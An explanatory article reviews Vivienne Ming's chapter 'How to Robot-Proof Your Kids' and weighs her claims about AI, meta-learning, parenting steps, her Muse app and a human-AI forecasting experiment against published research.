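# Vivienne Ming's How to Robot-Proof Your Kids: argument, advice and reception

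## The book and its argument that no skill is safe from AI

"How to Robot-Proof Your Kids" is a chapter in *Robot-Proof: When Machines Have All the Answers, Build Better People* (2026), by the American neuroscientist Vivienne Ming. It is about raising children for a world in which artificial intelligence does much of the work that people now train for. Ming calls a person robot-proof if their work keeps its value as AI spreads. She argues that people can become robot-proof even though no skill can.

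Ming is a theoretical neuroscientist, someone who studies the brain with mathematical models, and has founded several companies. Kalb (2026), in *Q&A with Vivienne Ming*, reports that she flunked out of university, was homeless for much of the 1990s, then returned and finished a degree in 15 months. According to INSEAD's *Vivienne Ming*, she was chief scientist at Gild, an early AI hiring company, where she built models on data about 122 million professionals. She cites that data set repeatedly in her case for the book. She also co-founded and chairs The Human Trust, a nonprofit that builds AI models for problems ranging from individual disabilities to economic inclusion.

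### From talk to chapter

Ming used the title ten years before the book came out. The programme of Microsoft's *Social Computing Symposium 2016* lists a talk by her called "How to Robot-Proof Your Kids", on how to "use technology to maximize your child's unique potential". The abstract contains nothing about machines taking jobs. A later speakers' listing, *Vivienne Ming keynote speaker*, gives the talk the subtitle "Improving Life Outcomes through Meta-Learning", which is closer to what the chapter became.

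Profiles of Ming later presented the talk as a book, but no separate book called *How to Robot-Proof Your Kids* seems to have come out. *Dr. Vivienne Ming*, a profile from her company Socos Labs, credits her with writing "How to Robot-Proof Your Kids" while also offering it as a lecture, and GMAC's *Dr. Vivienne Ming* uses the same wording. Celebrity Speakers' *Dr. Vivienne Ming* lists it as a 2019 publication. Promenade Speakers announced two books for 2021 but named only *The Tax on Being Different*. In Info-Tech's podcast *Top Neuroscientist Says AI Is Making Us DUMBER?*, recorded shortly before *Robot-Proof* was published, Ming said she had been working on it for ten years, so the promised book probably became the 2026 chapter.

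Much of the thinking also predates chatbots, and Ming has since adapted it to them. She already spoke of "craftsmen" and of robot-proofing children in Dialogue Review's *Dr Vivienne Ming, Hardwired for humanity*, an interview given soon after a program beat the world's best Go player. To illustrate a machine's limits, she said the Go program would lose badly if someone changed a single rule.

The finished book has 15 chapters in 288 pages. Most of the first seven, including "This Is Not the Industrial Revolution" and "Deprofessionalization", are about work and the economy. The middle chapters cover creativity and people working alongside AI, and chapter 10 is about what makes people robot-proof. Chapter 11, for parents, is only about 14 pages long. It is followed by chapters on robot-proofing yourself and your community. On Alchemist Accelerator's podcast *How to Use AI to Build Better Thinkers,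 Teams, & Companies* (2026), Ming said that lists of five things to do are not her style, so the how-to chapters offer "recipes" instead of rules.

### The argument

In *Becoming Robot-Proof*, an excerpt adapted from the book, Ming argues that for any routine skill or body of knowledge, someone can eventually build an AI that does the job more cheaply than a person. She told Info-Tech that when a skill is valuable enough for many people to practise, their work leaves a large record that developers can use to train a model. This reasoning also applies to skilled work such as reading X-rays and reviewing contracts.

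Ming also expects demand for labour to hold up at the bottom and the top of the job market and to fall in between, a pattern described as "U-shaped" in unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 672* (2026). Picking strawberries pays so little, she told Alchemist Accelerator, that hardly anyone has a reason to build a robot to do it, while software that does a professional's routine work pays for itself quickly. She told Kalb that in 2016 she predicted machines would write most code within a decade, and at the leading AI companies they now do.

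Ming concludes from this that skills are tools, including programming, factoring a polynomial and writing a grammatical sentence. AI is a tool too. The "craftsman", who can pick up whatever tool the next job needs, is the one who lasts. Ming still wants schools to teach hard skills, since a craftsman without tools is "hobbled", but she wants parents and teachers to stop guessing which skills will matter in 20 years. She expects only one job description to survive, "creative, adaptive problem explorer", for work that changes by the end of each day, and she admits that it sounds exhausting.

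To explain what these explorers do that AI cannot, Ming distinguishes two kinds of problem. In a well-posed problem, people understand the question and already know the answer, or at least how to find it. In an ill-posed problem, it is unclear what to ask or what would count as an answer. Her rule of thumb for Alchemist Accelerator was that if anyone with a similar education would give the same answer as you, the problem is probably well-posed. Reading an X-ray is mostly a well-posed problem, but deciding what to do for a particular patient, who may be an outlier, is much less so.

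Ming says in UC San Diego Today's *What Skills Do Humans Need to Become Robot Proof* that schools teach and grade almost entirely on well-posed problems, which trains children for the part of the work that a phone now does for free. She still wants children to do polynomials. She argues that people only get good at ill-posed problems by working through well-posed ones, because the practice changes how they think. Her favourite illustration is her graduate students at Berkeley, who know more about their topics than she does. She likes to say that they know everything and understand nothing, and that she is there to show them what to do when there is no map.

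The last step in Ming's argument is that institutions are slow to change how they raise capable adults. She reckons that a new generation of AI takes six months to build and a capable adult takes 30 years. She tells a story about her son, who has type 1 diabetes. She and her wife, both scientists, brought the hospital 15,000 measurements, and the staff asked them to cut these to 15 because that was all the form had room for. If schools and governments keep adapting at this pace, she expects a world in which some people's labour is worth more than an AI's and the great majority's is worth far less. She doubts that anyone could enforce a slowdown in AI, so she argues that institutions have to catch up.

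The book's introduction is titled "No Skill Is Robot-Proof", but the excerpt makes the claim only for *routine* skills and knowledge. To extend it to all skills, a reader has to accept that every skill becomes routine once enough people have practised it and written it down. This is plausible for coding but less obvious for calming a frightened child, for example, where little has been written down and the customer may care who does it.

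### What meta-learning contains

Ming's name for the craftsman's qualities is meta-learning, "the deeper abilities that enable learning itself". (Machine-learning researchers use the same word for an unrelated technique.) In an interview with Worth's *Vivienne Ming Wants to Make You a Cyborg* she glossed it as the ability to learn how to learn. The definition is stable, but the contents move around:

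| Where | What Ming includes |
| --- | --- |
| Ming, book excerpt | general cognitive ability, metacognition, mindset, emotional regulation, creativity |
| Alchemist Accelerator | resilience, working memory, numeracy and literacy for the young; communication and self-assessment for older learners |
| UC San Diego Today | curiosity, willingness to be wrong, intellectual humility, perspective-taking |
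| Worth | curiosity, resilience, intellectual humility, perspective-taking, "narrative agency" |
| unSILOed Podcast | curiosity, working memory, perspective-taking, intellectual humility |

Metacognition is noticing and steering your own thinking. Perspective-taking is working out what other people think and why. Intellectual humility is being willing to accept that you may be wrong and to respond with interest. Narrative agency is the sense of being the protagonist of your own life. Ming seems to use "mindset" mainly to mean the belief that hard work will pay off.

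The five items in the excerpt and the five in the Worth interview share no terms. Some are related, such as resilience and emotional regulation, and an interviewee can't be expected to recite a list. Still, the excerpt's list omits the social abilities that dominate the interviews, and a parent who read only one of these sources would come away with a different programme from a parent who read another. The inconsistency also makes the theory hard to test, because general cognitive ability is one of the better-studied predictors of how people do at work, and any bundle that includes it will predict something, whatever the other items contribute.

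### Three strategies Ming rejects

Parents are raising future employees, and Ming thinks most employers are preparing badly for AI. Brian Clegg, reviewing *Robot-Proof* for Pop Science Books, describes the three strategies she calls lazy.

One option is for a company to replace expensive professionals with cheaper technicians guided by AI. Ming calls this deprofessionalization. In *Worth*, she compares it to what happened to car mechanics when chains like Jiffy Lube standardised the oil change. The trade survived, but mechanics could no longer charge a premium for routine work. Deprofessionalization saves the company money but leaves it vulnerable to any rival that can do more than routine work.

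Another is the "A-Player Hunger Games", in which firms compete for a few supposed creative geniuses and outsource the rest. Ming objects that this treats creativity as fixed when people can develop it.

The remaining strategy, the "AI Bait-and-Switch", is the promise, which most parents will have heard, that AI will do the boring work and free everyone for the creative part. Ming disputes it with an economic model that builds on the work of Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, economists who study how automation changes demand for workers of different skill levels. She added a second dimension, whether work is routine or creative. In her model, AI that takes over routine tasks produces more routine work and no extra creative work. She told Alchemist Accelerator that if a bot reads and writes your emails, you get more emails.

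The key quantity in such models is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily a firm swaps one input for another when relative prices change. In the simplest textbook version, if AI divides the price of routine work by *k*, a cost-minimising firm raises its ratio of routine to creative work by a factor of *k*^σ, and its ratio of spending on the two by *k*^(σ−1). So routine work does grow relative to creative work, as Ming says. But spending shifts towards it only if σ is above 1, and the formula doesn't show whether people or machines do the extra work. If a bot reads all the extra emails, for example, they add no work for people. Ming is right that cheap routine work does not by itself lead to creative jobs. Her stronger claim, that people end up with more routine work, depends on assumptions about σ and about how much the machines' output needs checking.

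### Do grades and tests predict anything?

The case against schools relies on Ming's claim in the excerpt that knowledge and skills, along with the grades, test scores and degrees that go with them, "simply aren't predictive of employability and other life outcomes". A few lines later, she puts general cognitive ability first in her list of qualities that research links with success. As written, these two claims conflict, because school test scores correlate strongly with general cognitive ability. If that ability predicts success, the scores will too.

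In a much-cited 1998 review of decades of studies, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviewers had over-corrected their statistics, and lowered the figure to 0.31. That supports Ming against anyone who thinks IQ settles everything. But Sackett's team also found a correlation of 0.40 for tests of job knowledge, one of the highest in their analysis, which is roughly the opposite of what she says about knowledge. The evidence on degrees is closer to her view, as Schmidt and Hunter found only 0.10 for years of education. For grades, Philip Roth and colleagues reported in 1996 a correlation of about 0.16, and around twice that after corrections. All these measures therefore predict performance to some degree, contrary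 to the claim that they are "not predictive". The claim about employability also looks wrong, because graduates in most rich countries earn more and are out of work less often than other people, whatever the reason.

A milder version of the claim is more plausible. According to McGrath's *Vivienne Ming on Building Robot-Proof Humans*, the team at Gild looked for what separates great performers from adequate ones and found that social intelligence did, while skills and knowledge barely mattered, for programmers as much as for salespeople. That could well be true of the people in the data, but they were already professionals, and schools and employers had sorted most of them by grades and degrees before Gild saw them. When a group has been selected for a quality, that quality does little to distinguish its members. Height, for example, predicts little about who scores most in a professional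 basketball league, but it still matters for getting in.

Ming is more careful in conversation. She told Worth that IQ fails to predict thriving "above a fairly modest threshold", which implies that it has some predictive value below it. She told Info-Tech that anyone who denies that working memory and general intelligence predict life outcomes is being "willfully ignorant". In one of her own studies, she and her wife analysed university students' posts in a discussion forum and found that A students explored ideas and risked being wrong, while B students repeated correct answers. She told Alchemist Accelerator that this exploring also predicted faster graduation and a better-paid first job. If so, the students with the best grades also had the habit associated with the best outcomes, which suggests that grades do carry some information. Parents can reasonably conclude that good grades help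 but are not enough.

### Does ill-posed work stay human?

The other premise matters more, because everything Ming tells parents to build is meant for ill-posed problems. She has stated it with varying strength. She told Info-Tech that exploring the unknown is "the thing I cannot build an AI to do". By July 2026, on the unSILOed Podcast, she was claiming only that humans had a "relative advantage". That claim is safer but less comforting, since a worker can have a relative advantage in something and still earn little from it.

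Mathematics is the obvious challenge to Ming's argument. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported. AI had solved other famous problems in the months before. These problems were extraordinarily hard, but they were well-posed in the everyday sense that the question was exact and a computer could check the answer. Ming can reply that AI succeeded at the kind of problem that suits it best.

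Ming can call the Riemann hypothesis a well-posed problem only by changing her definition a little. She usually explains a well-posed problem as one where people already know the answer or the method, and nobody knew how to prove the hypothesis. It was not ill-posed either, since everyone knew exactly what the question was. Many clear questions have unknown answers, and under Ming's slogan that the known is finite and the unknown infinite, all of them belong to humans. AI has now begun to answer such questions. That leaves her argument with the smaller set of problems where the question itself is unclear, or where nobody can easily tell a good answer from a bad one.

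In that region the evidence of late 2026 still favours people. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the time horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. METR also tried tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. The gap exists because developers improve models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards success.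 It works best where a computer can check for success immediately, which isn't possible for tasks like choosing a research direction.

Everyday work also looks messier than benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times longer than what OpenAI saw on its own work and 41 times longer than what Google saw.

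So Ming's boundary is real for now, but it may not hold by the time today's children start work. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were improving on the hard-to-score tasks, and a six-year-old in 2026 will be looking for a first full-time job around 2042. Ming tells parents that nobody can guess which skills will matter in 20 years. The same uncertainty applies to her own guess that framing unclear questions will still be human work by then, and she doesn't explain what would permanently keep AI from doing it.

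Developing these abilities "isn't just about a better job", Ming said on the unSILOed Podcast. "It's about a better life." She also writes that the qualities that will make people robot-proof are the ones that predict good lives today and probably always have. If she is right, and if parents and schools can teach these qualities, a parent could act on her advice without taking a view on what AI will be able to do in 2042.

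## What parents and schools are told to do, and the evidence for it

Ming is confident that adults can teach these qualities. Ming writes in the excerpt that no six-week course produces meta-learning, but that "we do know how to develop it over time". The excerpt stays general. The concrete steps come from interviews, mainly the one with UC San Diego Today, so they are Ming's spoken advice rather than the text of chapter 11.

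The table lists the steps roughly by age. Ming doesn't explicitly state every pairing of step and ability, and the warning signs in the last column are inferences from research, not warnings she gives.

| Step | What to do | What it should build | Sign that it is going wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early talk and variety | Talk back and forth, read together, go to new places | Working memory, fluid intelligence | The adult does most of the talking |
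| Questions | Welcome a good question as warmly as a right answer | Curiosity | The child asks for the praise and ignores the reply |
| Productive failure | Let the child try a hard problem before anyone explains it | Resilience | The child is still lost after the explanation |
| Failure diary | Write down a mistake, what it taught and what changed | Intellectual humility | Entries stop at the mistake |
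| Perspective-taking | Ask what someone else thinks and why | Understanding of other people | The child guesses confidently and never checks |
| Fundamentals | Keep practising reading, writing and arithmetic | The tools for everything else | The child has opinions on a problem but can't do its sums |

Researchers have tested most of these steps, though Ming rarely names the studies behind her advice in interviews. The researchers usually report effects in standard deviations. An effect of 0.1 moves a child from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

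### Early childhood

Ming says that rich conversation, reading and varied experience support working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and the foundations of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). On The Model Health Show's *How Artificial Intelligence is Making Humans Dumber*, she said that cognitive skills are most open to change up to about age five or eight and are mostly "a maintenance game" afterwards.

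Dana Suskind, a surgeon who gives deaf children cochlear implants, came to similar advice through her patients. According to Michigan Public's *The Trojan Teddy Bear* (2026), she noticed that some children learned to follow speech easily after the operation while others struggled, and her search for the reason led her to the back-and-forth talk between small children and their carers. In 2021, Suskind, John List and Julie Pernaudet published two randomised trials of ways to encourage this talk. In the first, parents from 475 families watched short videos at the paediatrician's. The videos changed their beliefs but had no lasting effect on how they treated their children. In the second, 91 families had twelve home visits with feedback on their own conversations, and the children gained in vocabulary, maths and social skills. Telling parents to talk more is therefore probably not enough for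 many of them.

The best evidence on adult outcomes comes from two small American trials of early education for poor families. The Perry Preschool trial began in 1962 with 123 children. By age 40, 36% of the preschool group had been arrested five or more times, against 55% of the control group. In the Abecedarian trial, some of the 111 infants received full-time educational care until age five. By age 30, 23% of those who received it had a four-year degree, against 6% of those who did not.

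The Perry children's lead in IQ faded within a few years, so fluid intelligence is unlikely to explain the later benefits. James Heckman and colleagues traced much of the benefit to better behaviour. This fits Ming's broad view that character matters, but not her explanation of what early enrichment does. Not every programme works. In Tennessee, Kelley Durkin and colleagues followed 2,990 children whose parents had applied for state preschool. By sixth grade, the children who won a place by lottery had lower test scores and more discipline problems than those who did not. The Perry and Abecedarian families were also very poor, so a family that already talks and reads a lot should expect smaller benefits.

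### Questions and productive failure

For school-age children, Ming's first suggestion is to reward questions and build a culture that values asking them. According to NDTV's summary of her article for CNBC, she also told parents to "engineer serendipity" by setting up surroundings where children explore different interests and come across unexpected connections.

Children do seem to ask less at school. In the early 1980s Barbara Tizard and Martin Hughes recorded 30 four-year-old girls in Britain, who asked about 26 questions an hour at home and two at nursery. There is less evidence that encouraging questions changes how a child turns out. In a 2018 study of 6,200 American kindergarteners, Prachi Shah and colleagues found that more curious children did slightly better in reading and maths, but this correlation doesn't show that curiosity was the cause. If parents want to reward questions,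 an interested reply is safer than a sticker. Edward Deci and colleagues pooled 128 experiments in 1999 and found that prizes promised for doing a task made people less inclined to do it for its own sake, by 0.28 to 0.40 standard deviations depending on the terms.

Ming next suggests encouraging productive failure. She defines resilience as how likely someone is to succeed after failing, and says the only way to get more of it is to fail. In education research, "productive failure" has a narrower meaning, which comes from Manu Kapur. Students try to solve a problem before they are taught the method, and the teacher then uses their attempts to explain the standard solution.

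Tanmay Sinha and Kapur compared this order with the usual one, instruction first, in a 2021 meta-analysis of 53 studies. Students who tried problems before instruction did better by 0.36 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 64th. That is a large effect for a change that costs almost nothing. But instruction first worked better for pupils in grades two to five, and for teaching general skills rather than specific concepts. Both exceptions matter because Ming is advising parents of young children and wants to build general abilities. The evidence supports using productive failure to teach a 14-year-old what variance is, but it doesn't show that the method makes the student more resilient.

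The method is also uncomfortable. Ming told The Model Health Show that students hate active learning, where the teacher questions them instead of lecturing, because it exposes their misconceptions and makes them feel they have learned less. In 2019, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues found that Harvard physics students in active sessions scored higher on tests but thought they had learned less. A child's complaints are therefore a poor guide to whether the method is working. A parent learns more by giving the child a similar problem a few days later.

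### A homework task, worked through

To turn a well-posed piece of homework into an ill-posed problem, a parent can look for a question that sensible people would answer differently. Suppose a 12-year-old has to find the average journey time, in minutes, of two buses:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bus A | 20 | 18 | 22 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Bus B | 12 | 14 | 13 | 15 | 36 | 18 |

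Everyone who can take an average gets 20 and 18. The parent then asks a different question: which bus should you take to school?

Most children will probably pick bus B, because its average is lower. The parent lets this answer stand and asks what happens if school starts 25 minutes after the bus leaves. Bus B would then make the child late on Friday, while bus A would arrive in time every day. But bus B is four to nine minutes faster on the other four days, so a child who likes to sleep in might accept the risk. The child has to decide what "best" means, which the original exercise had settled in advance.

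If the child asks why Friday took so long, that is a good question. The table doesn't show whether the delay was a one-off accident, and if it was, bus B looks much better. The parent can add some perspective-taking by asking which bus the teacher would want the child to take, and why.

The next step, which a parent is likely to skip, is to explain that an average doesn't show how much the times vary. The range, the longest time minus the shortest, is 4 minutes for bus A and 24 for bus B. In Kapur's design, the failed attempt prepares the student for this explanation but doesn't replace it. A child who can't yet work out an average should learn that first.

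### The failure diary

The bus problem would make a good entry in what Ming calls a "failure diary". The child might write, "I chose B because of the average. I missed Friday. Next time I'll check the worst day first." Ming told UC San Diego Today that the point is to link mistakes to learning and progress, not to glorify failure. The CNBC article includes a similar "failure resume". She also recommends one to adults, according to *What Makes Humans Remarkable in the Age of AI with Vivienne Ming* (Kawasaki, 2026).

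Thrive Global describes the closest test of a failure diary, an experiment in which students spent 15 to 20 minutes writing about how a failure had changed them for the better and how they had achieved a success. It appears to be one that Brady Jones, Mesmin Destin and Dan McAdams published in 2018, reporting more persistence and better grades. Because the students also wrote about successes, the result doesn't support a diary of failures alone.

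Research gives good reason to expect such a diary to go wrong. In 2019, Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach found in five experiments with 1,674 people that participants learned less from being told they were wrong than from being told they were right, even when both messages contained the same information. Failure hurts, so people stop paying attention. Learning from it also takes more work, because, as Macmillan Learning's *Helping students learn from failure* points out, a person who fails has to find out why and make a new plan, while one who succeeds can do the same thing again. One remedy is to start with other people's failures, such as the exam questions that most of the class missed.

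Xiaodong Lin-Siegler tried a version of this with high school students. Those who learned about Albert Einstein's struggles later did better on tests, according to Science Friday's *Xiaodong Lin-Siegler On Failing Upward*. So a parent could write the first few entries in the diary themselves.

Schools can undo all this through grading. *Teaching the Inevitable*, a paper on university teaching, notes that students fear failure and that teachers tend to neglect failure as part of learning. A child who loses marks for every wrong attempt has good reason not to try, despite the diary. Teachers who want productive failure probably need to set some work that doesn't count towards a grade.

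### The belief that hard work pays off

The excerpt's most specific claim about teaching is that we know how to teach children to believe their hard work will pay off. This belief is close to what the psychologist Carol Dweck calls a growth mindset, the belief that people can develop their abilities. Researchers have tested growth mindset more thoroughly than anything else on Ming's list and have found small effects.

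In 2019 David Yeager and colleagues reported a trial with about 12,000 ninth-graders in a national sample of American schools. An online growth-mindset course of less than an hour raised the grades of lower-achieving students by 0.10 points, on a scale where an A is worth 4. A trial in 101 English primary schools the same year, in which teachers gave growth-mindset lessons to pupils aged 10 and 11, found no gain in test results. Brooke Macnamara and Alexander Burgoyne pooled 63 studies in 2023 and found an average effect on achievement of 0.05 standard deviations, which was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for publication bias. In a rival meta-analysis, Jeni Burnette and colleagues argued that the students who most need help benefit more than such averages suggest.

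Both sides could be right, because there is little reason to expect a large average effect. Victoria Sisk and colleagues found in 2018 that mindset and achievement correlate at only about 0.10. If the whole correlation is causal and a course strengthens children's growth mindset by half a standard deviation, their achievement would rise by 0.5 × 0.10, or 0.05 standard deviations. That may be worth an hour's course, especially for a struggling student, but it would do very little to make anyone robot-proof.

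Dweck has also warned against praising effort that isn't working. If a child says "I tried really hard" and then uses the same method again, the useful response is to suggest a different method.

### Other people, and the basics

In 2016, Stefan Hofmann and colleagues pooled controlled studies with about 1,500 young children and found that training improved perspective-taking by 0.75 standard deviations. That is the largest effect for any of these steps, though the tests often resembled the training. For older children, the danger is overconfidence. In 2018, Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley reported 25 experiments in which imagining another person's point of view did not make people better at judging it, but asking the person did. A child who has guessed why a friend is upset should therefore ask the friend.

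Ming's advice to keep teaching the fundamentals has more support than her argument about skills suggests. Greg Duncan and colleagues analysed six long-running studies in 2007 and found that maths skills at school entry were the best predictor of later school achievement, followed by reading and then attention. Social and emotional behaviour barely predicted later achievement, though that is only one of the outcomes Ming cares about. Knowledge also helps children think. In a 1988 experiment by Donna Recht and Lauren Leslie, weak readers who knew baseball understood a passage about a game better than strong readers who didn't.

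According to Hengesbaugh in *Thought for the week*, the economist Daniel Susskind agrees with Ming that adults can't guess which skills will be future-proof, but he concludes that children should above all master the basics. The productive-failure results give some support to putting the basics first for children under about ten.

### Does teaching the traits cause the success?

Library Speakers Consortium's *How to Robot-Proof Your Kids (and Yourself) with Dr. Vivienne Ming* (2026), an announcement for a library talk, says Ming's book explains what predicts long-term outcomes "across millions of little kids". But a trait can predict success without causing it. For example, a calm, well-off home might produce both a patient child and a good career. Even if patience does cause success, a parent may not know how to make a child more patient.

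In an article for LSE Business Review, Ming drew on her hiring data to call general cognitive ability, metacognition, creativity and similar qualities "the ultimate causal variables". But in 2026 she told The Model Health Show that they were "probably" causal. The weaker claim is easier to defend because the hiring data were observational. They can show which qualities successful professionals have, but not what effect teaching those qualities to other people would have.

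The evidence that a trait affects how children's lives turn out is strongest for self-control, which overlaps with the emotional regulation on Ming's list. Terrie Moffitt and colleagues followed 1,037 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. By age 32, 43% of the fifth with the least self-control in childhood had a criminal conviction, against 13% of the fifth with the most. Health and finances followed the same pattern, even after the researchers allowed for IQ and social class. They also compared British twins and found that the twin with less self-control at five was more likely to smoke at 12 and to do badly at school. Family income can't explain the difference, because twins share a home, but genes might, because these twins were fraternal.

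In 2016, Alex Piquero and colleagues pooled 41 trials of programmes to improve children's self-control. They found that the programmes raised self-control by 0.32 standard deviations and reduced delinquency by 0.27. These effects are useful, and several times larger than those for growth mindset. No comparable research on curiosity or intellectual humility, which Ming now emphasises most, follows children from the lesson into adult life.

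### Muse

Ming once had a way to collect this kind of evidence through Muse, an AI tool she created in 2016 with her wife Norma, a cognitive scientist. Muse sent parents suggestions by app or text message. In GBH's *Apps that aim to give parents superpowers* (2016), Ming said she was tired of using AI only for prediction. She called prediction a "cursed crystal ball" because, she said, telling parents that their child will win a Nobel Prize makes it less likely.

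Each day Muse asked the parent one question, such as whether the mother was the first in her family to go to college, or whether the child liked to lead. It then suggested a short activity suited to the child's age and the parent's earlier answers. One suggestion for a four-year-old was a game of Simon Says with words like "behind" and "between". A "why" button gave the purpose, in this case to promote divergent thinking, ingenuity, adaptability and fluid intelligence. Parents could later upload drawings and recordings of conversations. Ming wanted them to read the message, put the phone away and play for 10 to 30 minutes.

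By March 2018 Muse covered 50 traits and had about 2,700 users, according to Quartz's *Muse, an AI-powered parenting bot*. It updated a profile of each child but did not show parents the scores, because experts including the psychologist Angela Duckworth had warned that children treat such labels as fixed. Ming wrote in LSE Business Review that she aimed for Muse to offer, each day, the one activity with the biggest impact on that child's life.

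That promise required Muse to measure a child's traits, forecast how they would affect the child's life, and identify which activity would change them. In 2018 Ming's company was still working on measuring the traits, and was giving children conventional tests to check the AI's estimates. Jordan Shapiro, a philosopher at Temple University, doubted that the traits were clear enough, since what looks like empathy in a child depends partly on language. The Mings had published papers on predicting students' grades from their online discussions, but those involved a different tool and much older learners.

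The general idea was reasonable, since a randomised trial in San Francisco by Benjamin York, Susanna Loeb and Christopher Doss found that text messages to parents of preschoolers raised some early literacy scores by about 0.11 standard deviations. Muse seems never to have published a comparable result, and Ming didn't mention it in her 2026 interviews with Kalb and UC San Diego Today. Muse already chose each family's activities, so it could have randomly assigned half the families ordinary games instead. With 2,700 families and no dropouts, such a trial would have had a good chance of detecting an effect as small as the one in San Francisco.

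## Teaching children to argue with AI, and the experiment behind it

Muse gave parents an activity to do. Ming's advice on chatbots is more demanding, because the child has to think first and then use the AI to find out what is wrong with that thinking. She calls this "productive friction", and told Info-Tech that it means using AI to make people's work harder "in the ways that make them better".

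### The instructions

Children should attempt a task before asking AI about it. In a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *Is AI Cannibalizing Human Intelligence?*, Ming praises the student who struggles through a problem before checking the answer. Brookings (2026), a Washington think tank, gives parents of 10- to 14-year-olds much the same rule, "think first", and applies it to the whole household.

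Ming suggests asking the AI, after it has answered, for the strongest argument against its answer. A child who has picked the slower, steadier bus could ask for the best case for the faster one. Ming told Worth that parents should do this out loud in front of their children, catch the AI being wrong, and struggle to explain why.

For writing, Ming recommends what she calls the "Nemesis prompt", which she told Info-Tech is in the chapter on children. The writer finishes a draft alone, then tells the AI that it is their lifelong enemy, has found every mistake they ever made, and should now explain what is wrong with the draft and how to fix it. Ming used this prompt on her own chapters and rejected some of the criticism. She also asks the AI to play a bored reader and explain why the draft doesn't matter to them.

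I would be careful with this prompt for a child, for two reasons.

Ming told Info-Tech that harsh feedback from a machine doesn't hurt her, partly because she is on the autism spectrum and partly because she knows no person is giving it. A ten-year-old may take it harder, and people who feel they have failed tend to stop paying attention. On The Model Health Show she offered a gentler version, with the AI as a friendly but bluntly honest editor. An AI told to find faults will also usually produce some, even in good work. A parent can ask it for only the most serious fault and let the child decide whether it is real.

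Ming extends the habit to satnavs. She checks the suggested route, considers anything she knows that may be missing from Google's data, such as a football game that afternoon, and tries to get there faster by another route without speeding. A child in the passenger seat can join in by choosing a route before looking at the phone.

Her reason for the game is more alarming than the evidence warrants. She told The Model Health Show that she had predicted automated navigation would cause a rise in early-onset dementia, and that evidence for this has since accumulated. In 2020, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot found that people who used GPS more had a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years, but they retested only 13 people and did not study dementia.

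### The Information-Exploration Paradox

Ming's underlying worry is what she calls the Information-Exploration Paradox: "As the cost of information approaches zero, human exploration collapses." It is a paradox because readily available information should make exploring easier. Ming argues that people explore when not knowing bothers them, and an instant answer ends that discomfort before they start. She told Info-Tech that when Anthropic looked at how university students used Claude, almost none asked it what was wrong with their work.

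*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) examines a similar worry with an economic model of how AI changes people's incentives to learn and, over time, what a society knows. The model can show how knowledge could collapse, but not that it is collapsing now.

The best evidence for Ming's claim that students do better with AI and worse afterwards comes from a trial that Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on maths practice than those without one. When the researchers took the chatbot away, the same students scored 17% lower than those who had never had it. That is a real loss in maths learning, but the trial did not measure whether the students explored less.

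### The forecasting experiment

Ming's own evidence is an experiment she reported in July 2026 in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026). She recruited adults by flyer in Berkeley, California, and paid them $20 a session. The main study had 78 people aged 18 to 60, including 42 Berkeley students. Participants worked in teams of three, but each person entered their own forecasts.

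Twelve teams had no AI. The other fourteen each had one of four language models: GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro, and two small open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Ming took 30 yes-or-no questions about economics, business and international relations from Polymarket, a site where people bet money on future events. Each team got ten at random.

She graded the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. She multiplied it by 100, and lower scores are better. Someone who gives an 80% chance that the oil price will rise scores (0.8 − 1)² × 100 = 4 if it rises and (0.8 − 0)² × 100 = 64 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 25 whatever happens.

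The score, where lower is better, rewards honesty. If the true chance is 80%, a forecaster who says 80% will average 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 64 = 16, while one who exaggerates to 100% will average 20.

Ming then sorted the people who had AI into three groups. Automators accepted the model's answer with little thought. Validators used it to support a guess they had already made. Cyborgs argued with the model, suggesting reasons the obvious forecast might be wrong, and its replies brought them back to the data.

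| Forecaster | People | Average Brier score | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polymarket | – | 3.5 | – |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 3.8 | 3.5–4.1 |
| Models alone | – | 5.5 | – |
| Automators | 24 | 10.4 | 9.7–11.0 |
| Humans alone | 35 | 14.7 | 14.4–15.0 |
| Always 50% | – | 25 | – |
| Validators | 9 | 31.7 | 20.6–42.7 |

On average, the validators did worse than if they had answered 50% to everything, so they must have been confident in some wrong answers. The cyborgs' scores came close to the market's. The average for all 42 people with AI works out at about 13.6, hardly better than the 14.7 for people without it and much worse than the models alone. That fits a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

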